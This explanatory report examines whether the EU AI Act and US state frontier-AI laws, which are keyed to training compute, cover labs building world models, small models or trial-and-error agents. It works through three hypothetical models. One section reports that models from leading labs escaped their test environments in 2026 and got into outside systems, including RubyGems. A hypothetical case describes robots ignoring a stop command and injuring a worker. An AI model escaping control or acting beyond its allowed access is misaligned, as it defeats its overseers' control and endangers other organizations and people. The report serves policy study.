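# Whether AI safety frameworks and regulation built around large language models cover labs pursuing other approaches

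## What are AI safety rules keyed to, and which labs are working on something else?

AI safety rules are the laws, tests and company promises meant to keep the most capable AI systems from causing severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. Most date from 2023 or later, and the people who wrote them had large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, in mind. Laws usually cover models based on how much computing went into training them, and sometimes also on the developer's revenue or whether the model can produce language. Many leading companies also publish safety frameworks, which say how they will test for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. The tests mostly consist of typing requests to a model and judging what it writes back.

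Several well-funded startups are building systems that safety rules designed around large language models may not cover. Some of these systems produce 3D scenes or robot movements instead of text, and others may need far less computing power than today's leading models. Whether the rules apply is both a legal and a technical question, and the answer varies from lab to lab. Some people fear that if a breakthrough came from outside the usual method, governments would be measuring the wrong thing. Others reply that these labs are so far from dangerous capability that the gap in coverage does no harm today.

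### The usual recipe, and how to count its cost

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text. The network uses a huge number of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. Developers split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and have the network predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Developers call this long first phase pre-training. Shorter phases follow, such as fine-tuning, in which the model learns from smaller sets of examples to follow instructions or do particular tasks.

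This recipe became dominant because developers can improve an LLM predictably, mainly by adding data, parameters and computing power. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, describes the "scaling laws" behind this, in which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as the three inputs grow together. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, but performance jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 training operations.

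That last figure is a quantity of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is easy to confuse with chip speed, which is measured in operations per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, which performs 312 trillion operations per second at its rated speed, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Multiplying that by the number of chips gives the total for a week-long training run.

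Outsiders rarely know how many chips a company used or for how long, but they often know the size of the model and of its training data, and that is enough for a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI set out this shortcut in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

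Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the shortcut should count only those. There is also disagreement about what belongs in the compute total. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only around 1% to the total when they wrote. The choice made little difference for an LLM in 2024. But a system that learns by trial and error from the start has no separate pre-training run, so it is hard to say what a pre-training figure for it would mean.

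### Why lawmakers chose compute

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. The first one in force was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, which required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, with a presumption that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations carry "systemic risk". California's legislature passed a bill with a compute threshold, introduced by Senator Scott Wiener in February 2024, but the governor vetoed it. An early draft of a Chinese AI law also listed training compute among its criteria.

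Training compute appealed to regulators mostly for practical reasons. They would ideally like to know how dangerous a model is, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A company can estimate training compute before it starts. The figure is easy to calculate, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler argue that the threshold is difficult to dodge because a developer who cuts compute to stay under it will generally end up with a weaker model, which poses less risk.

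Heim and Koessler qualify that argument by saying the link between compute and capability holds "for a given model architecture and training algorithm". This condition mattered little to lawmakers in 2023, since the leading companies all used much the same architecture and training method. Heim and Koessler expected the link to loosen as methods improved, though perhaps gradually. They also wanted compute to serve only as a first filter, followed by closer examination of the models it caught. That examination is a sensible safeguard against catching too much, but it would miss a dangerous model that used too little compute to trigger the filter.

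### Four ways to leave the recipe

An alternative-paradigm lab is a company that mainly pursues something other than scaling up conventional language models. These companies otherwise have little in common. Whether AI safety rules cover them depends a lot on what each one changes about the usual approach, so grouping them by that change is useful.

Some labs have moved from language models to world models as their main product. World models predict how an environment will change, often in response to actions, and a machine can use them to plan. Oreskovic (2026) writes in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* that LLMs learn from text, while world models learn from data such as video, with the aim of understanding things like how a ball bounces.

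The purest example of a lab taking another approach is AMI Labs, the Paris startup of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun considers LLMs useful but not a route to real intelligence (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). The company says its models will predict how situations evolve and what actions lead to, so that they can plan (quoted in Singapore EDB, *AI godfather raises S$1.3 billion for startup*). AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion (Bloomberg Government, *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026). By September it had not announced a product, and one of its vice presidents told a conference that month that the company was in a "research and building phase" (ClawBeat, *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*, 2026, summarizing a TechCrunch report).

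World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded in 2024, is much further along commercially. It released its newest model, Atlas, on 12 November 2026 with tools for outside developers. Atlas generates images, video and 3D scenes. Four days later, the chipmaker AMD announced that it had completed its purchase of World Labs, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026). The price was $8.2 billion, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026). World Labs' researchers are continuing their work inside AMD.

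Atlas also differs less from large language models than the phrase "world model" suggests. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that takes text as one of its inputs and can follow complex written prompts. The company reports that performance improves with more training compute and expects this to continue.

Investors are still funding startups that build world models. Odyssey ML raised €267 million in June 2026 from investors including Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026). In September, Emulate, a startup whose founders had worked on Google DeepMind's Genie world models, was in talks to raise up to $700 million, according to Dina (2026), *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*.

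Other companies still make language models but design them differently. Nearly all well-known LLMs use an architecture called the transformer and write one token after another. Inception, a California startup that raised $50 million in November 2025, sells a family of models called Mercury that use diffusion, which means they start from noise and refine many tokens at once. This makes them fast. Liquid AI, a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replaces much of the transformer with components that need less computation, so that its models can run on phones and laptops. It raised $250 million in December 2024 in a round led by AMD, and has released several of its models for anyone to download. Both companies' models answer typed questions, and for the purposes of regulation they are ordinary language models, unless the new designs turn out to need much less compute for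 the same ability.

A more radical group of labs changes how the system learns. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries things, receives a score and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. LLM developers use this too, but generally on a model already trained on a large part of the internet. Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, wants its systems to learn mostly from experience. Its founder, David Silver, led the DeepMind team behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Press reports in early 2026 put the company's first funding round at around $1 billion. Flapping Airplanes, which launched in January 2026 with $180 million, takes the human brain as evidence that a system can learn from far less data than an LLM needs. Both companies were at the research stage when they announced themselves.

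Finally, some labs make very small models. Sapient Intelligence, based in Singapore, published a "hierarchical reasoning model" in 2025 with only 27 million parameters, which learned to solve hard Sudoku puzzles and mazes from about a thousand examples of each. A Samsung researcher, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, followed with a model of 7 million parameters. Both are narrow puzzle-solvers, but they matter for governance because somebody might get general ability out of a model that costs almost nothing to train.

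The sorting is rough, and a company can sit in two places. Liquid AI's models are unusual in design and also small.

### Three test cases

Labs keep many details private, including the ones that determine whether a rule applies, so three hypothetical models make the question easier to answer. Their numbers are chosen to separate features that normally come together in a leading LLM.

Case 1 is a world model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion video tokens (each a small patch of the picture across a few frames). It takes no text prompts and outputs no language. Its training compute is 6 × 8 billion × 20 trillion, or 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about three times GPT-3's. Atlas doesn't match this case because it accepts written prompts. AMI describes something closer to it.

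Case 2 is a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 1 billion × 10 trillion, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP, a fifth of GPT-3's total. Suppose that it matches the best models in the world today. Its size is realistic, since Liquid AI reported training its LFM2 models on 10 trillion tokens in 2025, and the version with 1.2 billion parameters works out at 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Its performance, however, assumes a leap well beyond the usual progress. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, developers would need about eight years to match a 10^26 FLOP model using only Case 2's compute.

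Case 3 is an agent trained in simulators with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a total assumed for this example. It plans and acts but produces no text. By the six-operations rule, a network with 20 billion parameters would reach that total after roughly 170 trillion tokens of simulated experience. The true number would be somewhat lower, because an agent also uses compute to choose its actions.

| | Case 1: world model | Case 2: small language model | Case 3: simulator agent |
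|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 9.6 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Relative to the EU's 10^25 | 9.6% | 0.6% | 200% |
| Relative to 10^26, the figure in the 2023 US order | about 1% | 0.06% | 20% |
| Weeks of work for one A100 chip at full rated speed | about 5,000 | about 320 | about 105,000 |
| Produces language | No | Yes | No |

Chips never sustain their full rated speed, so real runs would take longer than the table implies. A startup with 320 of these chips could still train Case 2 in weeks.

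Each of the three models belongs to a startup with almost no revenue. This is realistic for a company like AMI, which has a billion dollars in the bank but has announced nothing for sale. Revenue matters because some American rules reserve their heaviest duties for developers with large revenues. A startup's position can also change suddenly, as it did for World Labs when AMD bought it.

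## Does the EU AI Act reach a model that is small or does not produce language?

The EU's AI Act can cover a model that is small or produces no language, but somebody has to decide that it does, because the simple tests that normally settle the matter would exclude it. The duties fall on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, wherever that company is based. Every provider must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although providers of open-source models can skip most of the documentation. If the model also carries systemic risk, the provider must test for severe risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These extra duties are the ones that matter for preventing catastrophe, and they apply only to models that already count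 as general-purpose.

### What counts as general-purpose

The definition in Article 3(63) of the Act covers any model that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. The definition does not require language or any particular training method. It mentions self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, as LLMs do, but only as one possible kind of training.

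A company cannot easily check its model for significant generality, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. A model should normally count as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can either generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

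The compute threshold builds on the Act's preamble, which treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and learned by self-supervision from a large amount of data. Training a model of that size typically takes about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission first proposed a lower threshold, but raised it because the models below 10^23 FLOP in its list of examples came from non-commercial groups such as universities, and it thought those models unrepresentative. That reasoning now looks weaker, because Liquid AI, a company, trained the 1.2-billion-parameter version of its LFM2 with less than 10^23 FLOP. With the same amount of training data, a model would need about 1.7 billion parameters to reach the threshold.

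The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because, in its view, no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It added text-to-image and text-to-video models because they are flexible too, though usually narrower. The criterion fits today's AI, since the strongest general models all produce language. But AMI Labs is trying to build highly capable general models that don't, and if it succeeds, the criterion will exclude them just when regulators need to cover them.

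Two of the European Commission's examples of models outside the definition are close to what the alternative-paradigm labs are building: one trained specifically to play chess or video games, and one trained specifically to model weather patterns or "physical systems". Each uses 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, but fails the criterion if it cannot generate language or work from text prompts. The Commission adds that if the model can do only a narrow set of tasks, this confirms that it is not general-purpose. A world model that was useful for many different jobs would lack that confirmation.

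In its published answers to common questions about the guidelines, the European Commission calls the criterion "not an absolute rule". A model that transcribes speech can meet the criterion and still not be covered, because it does nothing else. The rules also cover a model that does not meet the criterion if, "exceptionally", it shows significant generality and can competently do a wide range of tasks.

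Case 2, the small language model, is in scope under this exception. Its 6 × 10^22 FLOP is 60% of the threshold, but we assume it can do whatever the world's best models can. The Commission's example of a small language model that is out of scope, at 10^22 FLOP, differs from Case 2 because it cannot do a wide range of tasks.

Case 1, the world model, is harder. Its training used nearly ten times the threshold compute, but it takes no text and produces none. Its maker would say that it does a single task, predicting video, and so resembles the model of physical systems. The Commission could reply that it does many tasks, because robots, cars and warehouse machines can all plan with it. The preamble would support that reply, since Case 1 has 8 billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision. But a preamble only guides interpretation in EU law, and the Commission's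 own guidelines point the other way, so Case 1 is probably outside the general-purpose rules today. A robot that relied on it could still come under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, which depend mainly on what people use a system for.

Case 3, the simulator agent, used 200 times the threshold compute. It resembles the game-playing example, and the preamble does not settle its status because the agent learned by trial and error. Whether it counts as general therefore depends entirely on how broad its abilities are. An agent that could run a warehouse and manage an investment fund would be general in any ordinary sense of the word, but one that had mastered only a family of similar simulators would not.

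### The same world model, with and without a text box

A small change to its interface can make a world model meet the criterion. Suppose the company behind Case 1 trains its model a little further on captioned videos, so that a user can type a description of a forklift turning left and get a clip of it. The model would then generate video from text, and its training compute already exceeded 10^23, so it would meet the criterion in full. World Labs' Atlas, which generates video and accepts written prompts, would also meet it if its training used enough compute.

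A model might not generate images at all. LeCun has long advocated one such design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture. One network, the encoder, compresses a stretch of video into a list of numbers that keeps what is useful for prediction and drops details like the exact movement of leaves on a tree. A second network takes that list and a proposed action and predicts the list a moment later. To plan, the system runs this prediction for many actions and picks the one whose predicted list is closest to the list for its goal.

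Such a model does not output text, images or video, so it fails the criterion however much compute it used. It might have learned as much about the physical world as the captioned version, or more. The Commission wanted a test that companies could apply easily, and outputs are easy to check. But the resulting test depends more on how people use a model than on what the model has learned.

### Systemic risk

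A general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will, which can be well before training ends. The provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence, and promising good safeguards is not enough. The Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to change as models improve.

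The outcome in Case 3 depends on whether the agent counts as a general-purpose model. Training it took twice the compute that triggers the presumption. If the agent is not general-purpose, the presumption does not apply, and the company has no obligations to the Commission under these rules. If it is, the company should have notified the Commission during training at the latest, and all the safety duties apply once the model is on the market. The company itself makes the first assessment of whether its model is general-purpose.

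Case 2 matches the best models in the world, so it meets the Act's test for systemic risk, and its provider has the extra duties from the moment it does. But because it used only 0.6% of the threshold compute, it is not presumed to meet that test under the Act, and the provider does not have to notify anyone. The European Commission explains in a footnote that only the compute thresholds can trigger a notification until it adopts further rules.

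Those further rules could be benchmarks or other direct measures of capability, which the Commission can add through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, has done some of the groundwork. It brought together experts on categorizing models and published six reports from the project (JRC, 2025). But LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note from February 2026 listed systemic-risk criteria as "de-prioritised", and adds that this might not rule out adoption that year. Without such criteria, the company behind Case 2 could be breaking the law, and neither it nor anyone else would have an agreed way to tell.

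A company must also count the compute it used to generate synthetic training data towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold, unless the data is public. Suppose a model with 600 billion parameters generated all 10 trillion of Case 2's training tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, that adds 2 × 600 billion × 10 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts Case 2 over the threshold.

However, the count excludes the compute used to train the larger model and any experiments that only taught the researchers a more efficient method. A lab like Flapping Airplanes, which is looking for ways to learn from much less data, could use a lot of compute to find one and then report only the small final training run. The accounting is therefore more likely to catch a small model that learned from a larger one than a small model built with a new method, though the second would be more surprising.

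### Designation

The Act lets the Commission designate a general-purpose model that falls below the threshold if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, presents these alerts as an addition to monitoring by the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body.

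*General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm Hannes Snellman, reproduces the criteria for designation in the Act's preamble, which include the training data, the number of users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The full list in Annex XIII also refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each kind of input and output, such as biological sequences. That would let the Commission compare a world model with other world models instead of with chatbots. An autonomous agent like Case 3 would score highly on some of these criteria even if it produced no language. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it would first have to show that the agent or the world model is one. Having no users would also count against designating a startup's model.

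The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2025, but it is unclear whether it has ever used it on grounds of capability. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission must publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secrets, so a designation should eventually become public.

The Case 2 model would be easy to notice if its maker released it, because a model that fits on a phone and matches the world's best would be news within hours. But the Commission would need to examine the model and reach a decision, and by then thousands of people could have downloaded copies that no recall could retrieve.

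| | Case 1: world model | Case 2: small language model | Case 3: simulator agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute relative to 10^23 FLOP | 9.6 times | 60% | 200 times |
| Meets the output test | No | Yes | No |
| General-purpose | Probably not | Yes, by exception | Only if its abilities are broad |
| Compute relative to 10^25 FLOP | 9.6% | 0.6% | 200% |
| Company must notify the Commission | No | No | Only if general-purpose |
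| Route to the extra safety duties | General-purpose finding, then designation | Capability itself, or designation | Automatic once general-purpose |

### Models that never leave the lab

The Act's definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. AMI Labs was still in its research phase in September 2026, so it has few obligations under these rules yet, whatever its models can do and even though its offices are in Paris.

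A company can place a model on the market without selling it, for example by offering it free through an app or as a download. The European Commission also counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A startup that used Case 3 to run warehouses for clients would probably be covered even if no client ever used the model directly. If a startup used Case 3 only to help design its next model, that would look more like research.

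In the summer of 2026, models from leading labs broke out of their test environments and got into other organizations' systems. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the cases raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Commission seems to have little doubt that it does. It told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. Soares also reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the Act, after models escaped from testing in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

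Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that experts do not agree on how the AI Office can use its powers when a company is still testing a model. He pointed out that the Act is product legislation and that its central concepts are about putting things on the market. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the powers it needs, but even he described the power to restrict or recall models as applying to those "placed on the EU market".

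The two positions are closer than they sound. The guidelines discuss companies that train a model "with a view to placing it on the market", and the most natural reading is that the safety duties cover the whole development of a model that is meant for sale. That reading fits OpenAI and Anthropic, which regularly release models in Europe, but it is much harder to apply to a lab that says it is doing research and has no product planned. Such a lab could train a dangerous agent, keep it in-house and reasonably argue that it had no obligations to the European Commission, at least until something went wrong. The wording is awkward even for the lab's main training run, because the Commission counts development from the start of a "large pre-training run", which an agent like Case 3 may not have.

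### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, ask for safety measures and have a model taken off the market. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026), it can evaluate models even before release, though Gori's doubts apply to that power as well. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, including a startup with almost no revenue, the maximum is therefore €15 million. That is less than 2% of what AMI raised in March, and having a model taken off the market is the more serious threat for a company that wants to sell in Europe.

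The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the companies but said the requests dealt with cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. An Agence Europe report linked by Soares puts the number of providers at more than 30, so the requests went well beyond the few famous labs. It is not public whether any of the startups in this field received one.

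In October, Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. It sent them after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that relays Euronews' reporting. The AI Office already knew both companies well, but less prominent ones mostly have to come forward themselves. Mätzler notes that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk on their own. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) complains more broadly that providers' own criteria still partly decide what compliance and "frontier" mean. A world-model company that reads the guidelines, concludes that it is out of scope and says nothing would be acting reasonably.

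The Commission would then have to look for the model with few staff. The unit that uses the new powers has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and complaints, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing. The Commission may be most likely to learn of an unreleased model from an obscure lab through a whistleblower. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier labs, but this would cover only labs that count as frontier.

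### Pressure to raise the threshold

The debate in Brussels over the 10^25 threshold has mostly been about whether it catches too many models, not too few. When the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained the figure, a training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies made systemic-risk models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that by July 2025 France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to spare their own firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on catastrophic risk from AI, also supported a revision. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) expected in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would pass 10^25 within months, and the Commission still had not committed to a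 change. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without reopening the law, and it accepts in its answers on the guidelines that it must do so when technology requires it.

If it raised the threshold to 10^26, nothing would change for Cases 1 and 2, which are already below the present one. Case 3 would go from twice the threshold to a fifth of it, so even if it counted as general-purpose, its maker would no longer have to notify anyone. Nor would the makers of language models between 10^25 and 10^26. Most of those models are probably well behind the leaders, which is a good reason to raise the threshold. But any that kept up with the leaders would have done so by using compute more efficiently. A higher threshold would therefore exempt these efficient models, which most deserve scrutiny, along with the weak ones it was meant to exempt.

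There is still a decent case for raising the compute threshold. A team of 36 busy with dozens of unremarkable models has little time to look for an unusual one, and the Commission could still designate an efficient model that turned out to be dangerous. But this works only if the Commission can spot such a model, which it can't do from a compute figure. In the February note that LexisNexis summarized, reviewing the compute threshold became a priority for 2026, while the criteria for systemic risk became a lower one. If the Commission raises the threshold first and leaves the criteria for later, efficient models will lose the automatic check before anything replaces it.

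## Do American state and federal rules reach a startup with little revenue?

American state laws on frontier AI apply only to models that reach 10^26 FLOP of training compute, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and state officials can't extend them to models below that level. A startup that crosses the threshold but has little revenue has some duties under these laws, but is exempt from the main ones, including the duty to have a safety framework. The federal government has published no threshold and deals with models one at a time, using criteria it has mostly kept secret.

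### Three states, one definition

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The law made California the first state to regulate developers of frontier models directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Both borrow so much from California's law that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a single template.

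The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as one that the developer trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and can adapt to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* set the same conditions. None of these conditions requires the model to use language. The laws define an AI model as a system whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", which fits a robot controller as well as a chatbot.

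The state definition therefore fits world models better than the European Commission's output test does, but the laws leave two points unsettled. A company whose model only predicts video could argue that it has one kind of output, while a state could reply that video of anything at all is general. An agent that learns by trial and error produces its own experience, so a lawyer for Ineffable Intelligence might argue that a simulator isn't a data set.

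A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer, so a lab can't lower it by calling reinforcement learning something other than pre-training. But the laws do not mention compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts, or compute used to run a simulator while an agent learns in it.

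A company is a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training such a model, even if it has no plans to sell the model. This is an advantage over the EU's rules, which are hard to apply to a lab with no product. The company must have used the compute itself, or intend to, so a startup that lightly fine-tunes someone else's very large model would probably not qualify.

### All three test cases fall below the threshold

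None of the three test cases is a frontier model. Case 1, the world model, used about 1% of the threshold compute, and Case 3, the simulator agent, used 20%. Their makers would have no duties under the three laws even with billions in revenue.

Case 2, the small language model, is the most worrying. It matches the best models in the world, but the American state laws give its developer no safety duties. Its training used 0.06% of their compute threshold, and adding the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP that a larger model might have spent writing its training data would bring the total only to about 12%. The EU's AI Act does give its provider safety duties because of what the model can do, even if enforcing them would be difficult.

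New York comes closest to having a way to extend coverage. Its law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider extra reporting requirements. But the office can only implement the existing law, which is about frontier models, so it probably could not cover models below the threshold.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses training compute to determine which models carry special safety duties. Its enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, which again leaves out all three cases.

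### What $500 million in revenue changes

A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Money from investors is not revenue, so AMI Labs could raise another billion dollars without getting closer to the threshold.

Most of the three laws' requirements apply only to large developers. The table compares what the laws require of those developers with what they require of a startup that has trained a frontier model but has no revenue.

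| Duty | Startup with no revenue | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model on release | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | California and Illinois | California and Illinois |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes, in Illinois from 2028 |
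| Publish summaries of risk assessments on release | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| File a statement of ownership and contacts | No | New York and Illinois |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | No | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Civil penalties for violations | No | Up to $1 million each in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in the other two |

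Suppose a California startup with no revenue trains a world model using 2 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 200 times the compute of Case 1. By the six-operations rule, it could reach that figure with 500 billion parameters and about 67 trillion video tokens. Suppose also that the model counts as a foundation model, because it learned from video of almost everything and customers can use it for robots, cars and factory planning.

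The startup becomes a frontier developer on the first day of training. It has to publish a short report only if it later releases the model to customers. The report must give the release date, the intended uses, any restrictions, a way to contact the company, the kinds of output the model supports, and the languages it supports, which can be listed as "none". Giving the model to an outside group mainly for testing doesn't count as a release.

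Reporting incidents is a more useful duty because it also applies before release. For example, the model might steer robots in a warehouse trial, and the robots might ignore a command to stop and break a worker's arm. Loss of control that causes bodily injury is a "critical safety incident" under all three laws, whether or not the model produces text. The startup would have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, or 72 hours to tell the authorities in New York or Illinois if their law applied. If people were still in imminent danger, it would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority such as the police.

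But under all three laws, the startup can train and release its world model without testing it for dangers. A large developer has to explain how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control.

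The startup could also break these rules with little risk of a penalty. The civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a startup that hid the warehouse accident would not face one. Other laws, such as those on workplace injuries, would still apply. In California, employees can sue a company that punishes them for reporting a serious danger, and the court can make it pay their legal fees if they win. But this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a startup with no safety staff may have nobody who qualifies.

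The startup's position would change as soon as a big company took control of it, because the revenue threshold also counts the revenue of affiliates. These are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. AMD's yearly revenue is in the tens of billions, so World Labs is now well past the threshold and will have the full set of duties if it trains a frontier model. Amazon's revenue would not count toward Odyssey ML's unless its investment gave it control. A startup that stayed independent and earned its first $600 million in 2027 would become a large developer on 1 January 2028.

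California's legislature set the revenue threshold to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and revenue is much easier to verify than capability. But a startup that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP isn't small or obviously behind the frontier. The European Commission estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars, which implies hundreds of millions for this one. For a company that has spent that much, the cost of writing a safety framework is comparatively very small. In practice, the revenue threshold protects companies that have a lot of capital and no product yet, including several alternative-paradigm labs.

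The loss is smaller than it looks from the table, because even large developers mostly just have to disclose information. The California Assembly noted in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards and only makes developers explain "whether and how" they handle catastrophic risks. A large developer could publish a weak framework, follow it, and still comply with the bill. But the public could see that the framework was weak, and the attorney general could sue if the developer didn't follow it.

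### California's yearly review

California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year. The department can suggest changes to them, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The review does not cover the definition of a foundation model, so it would not automatically settle how the law treats a self-taught agent.

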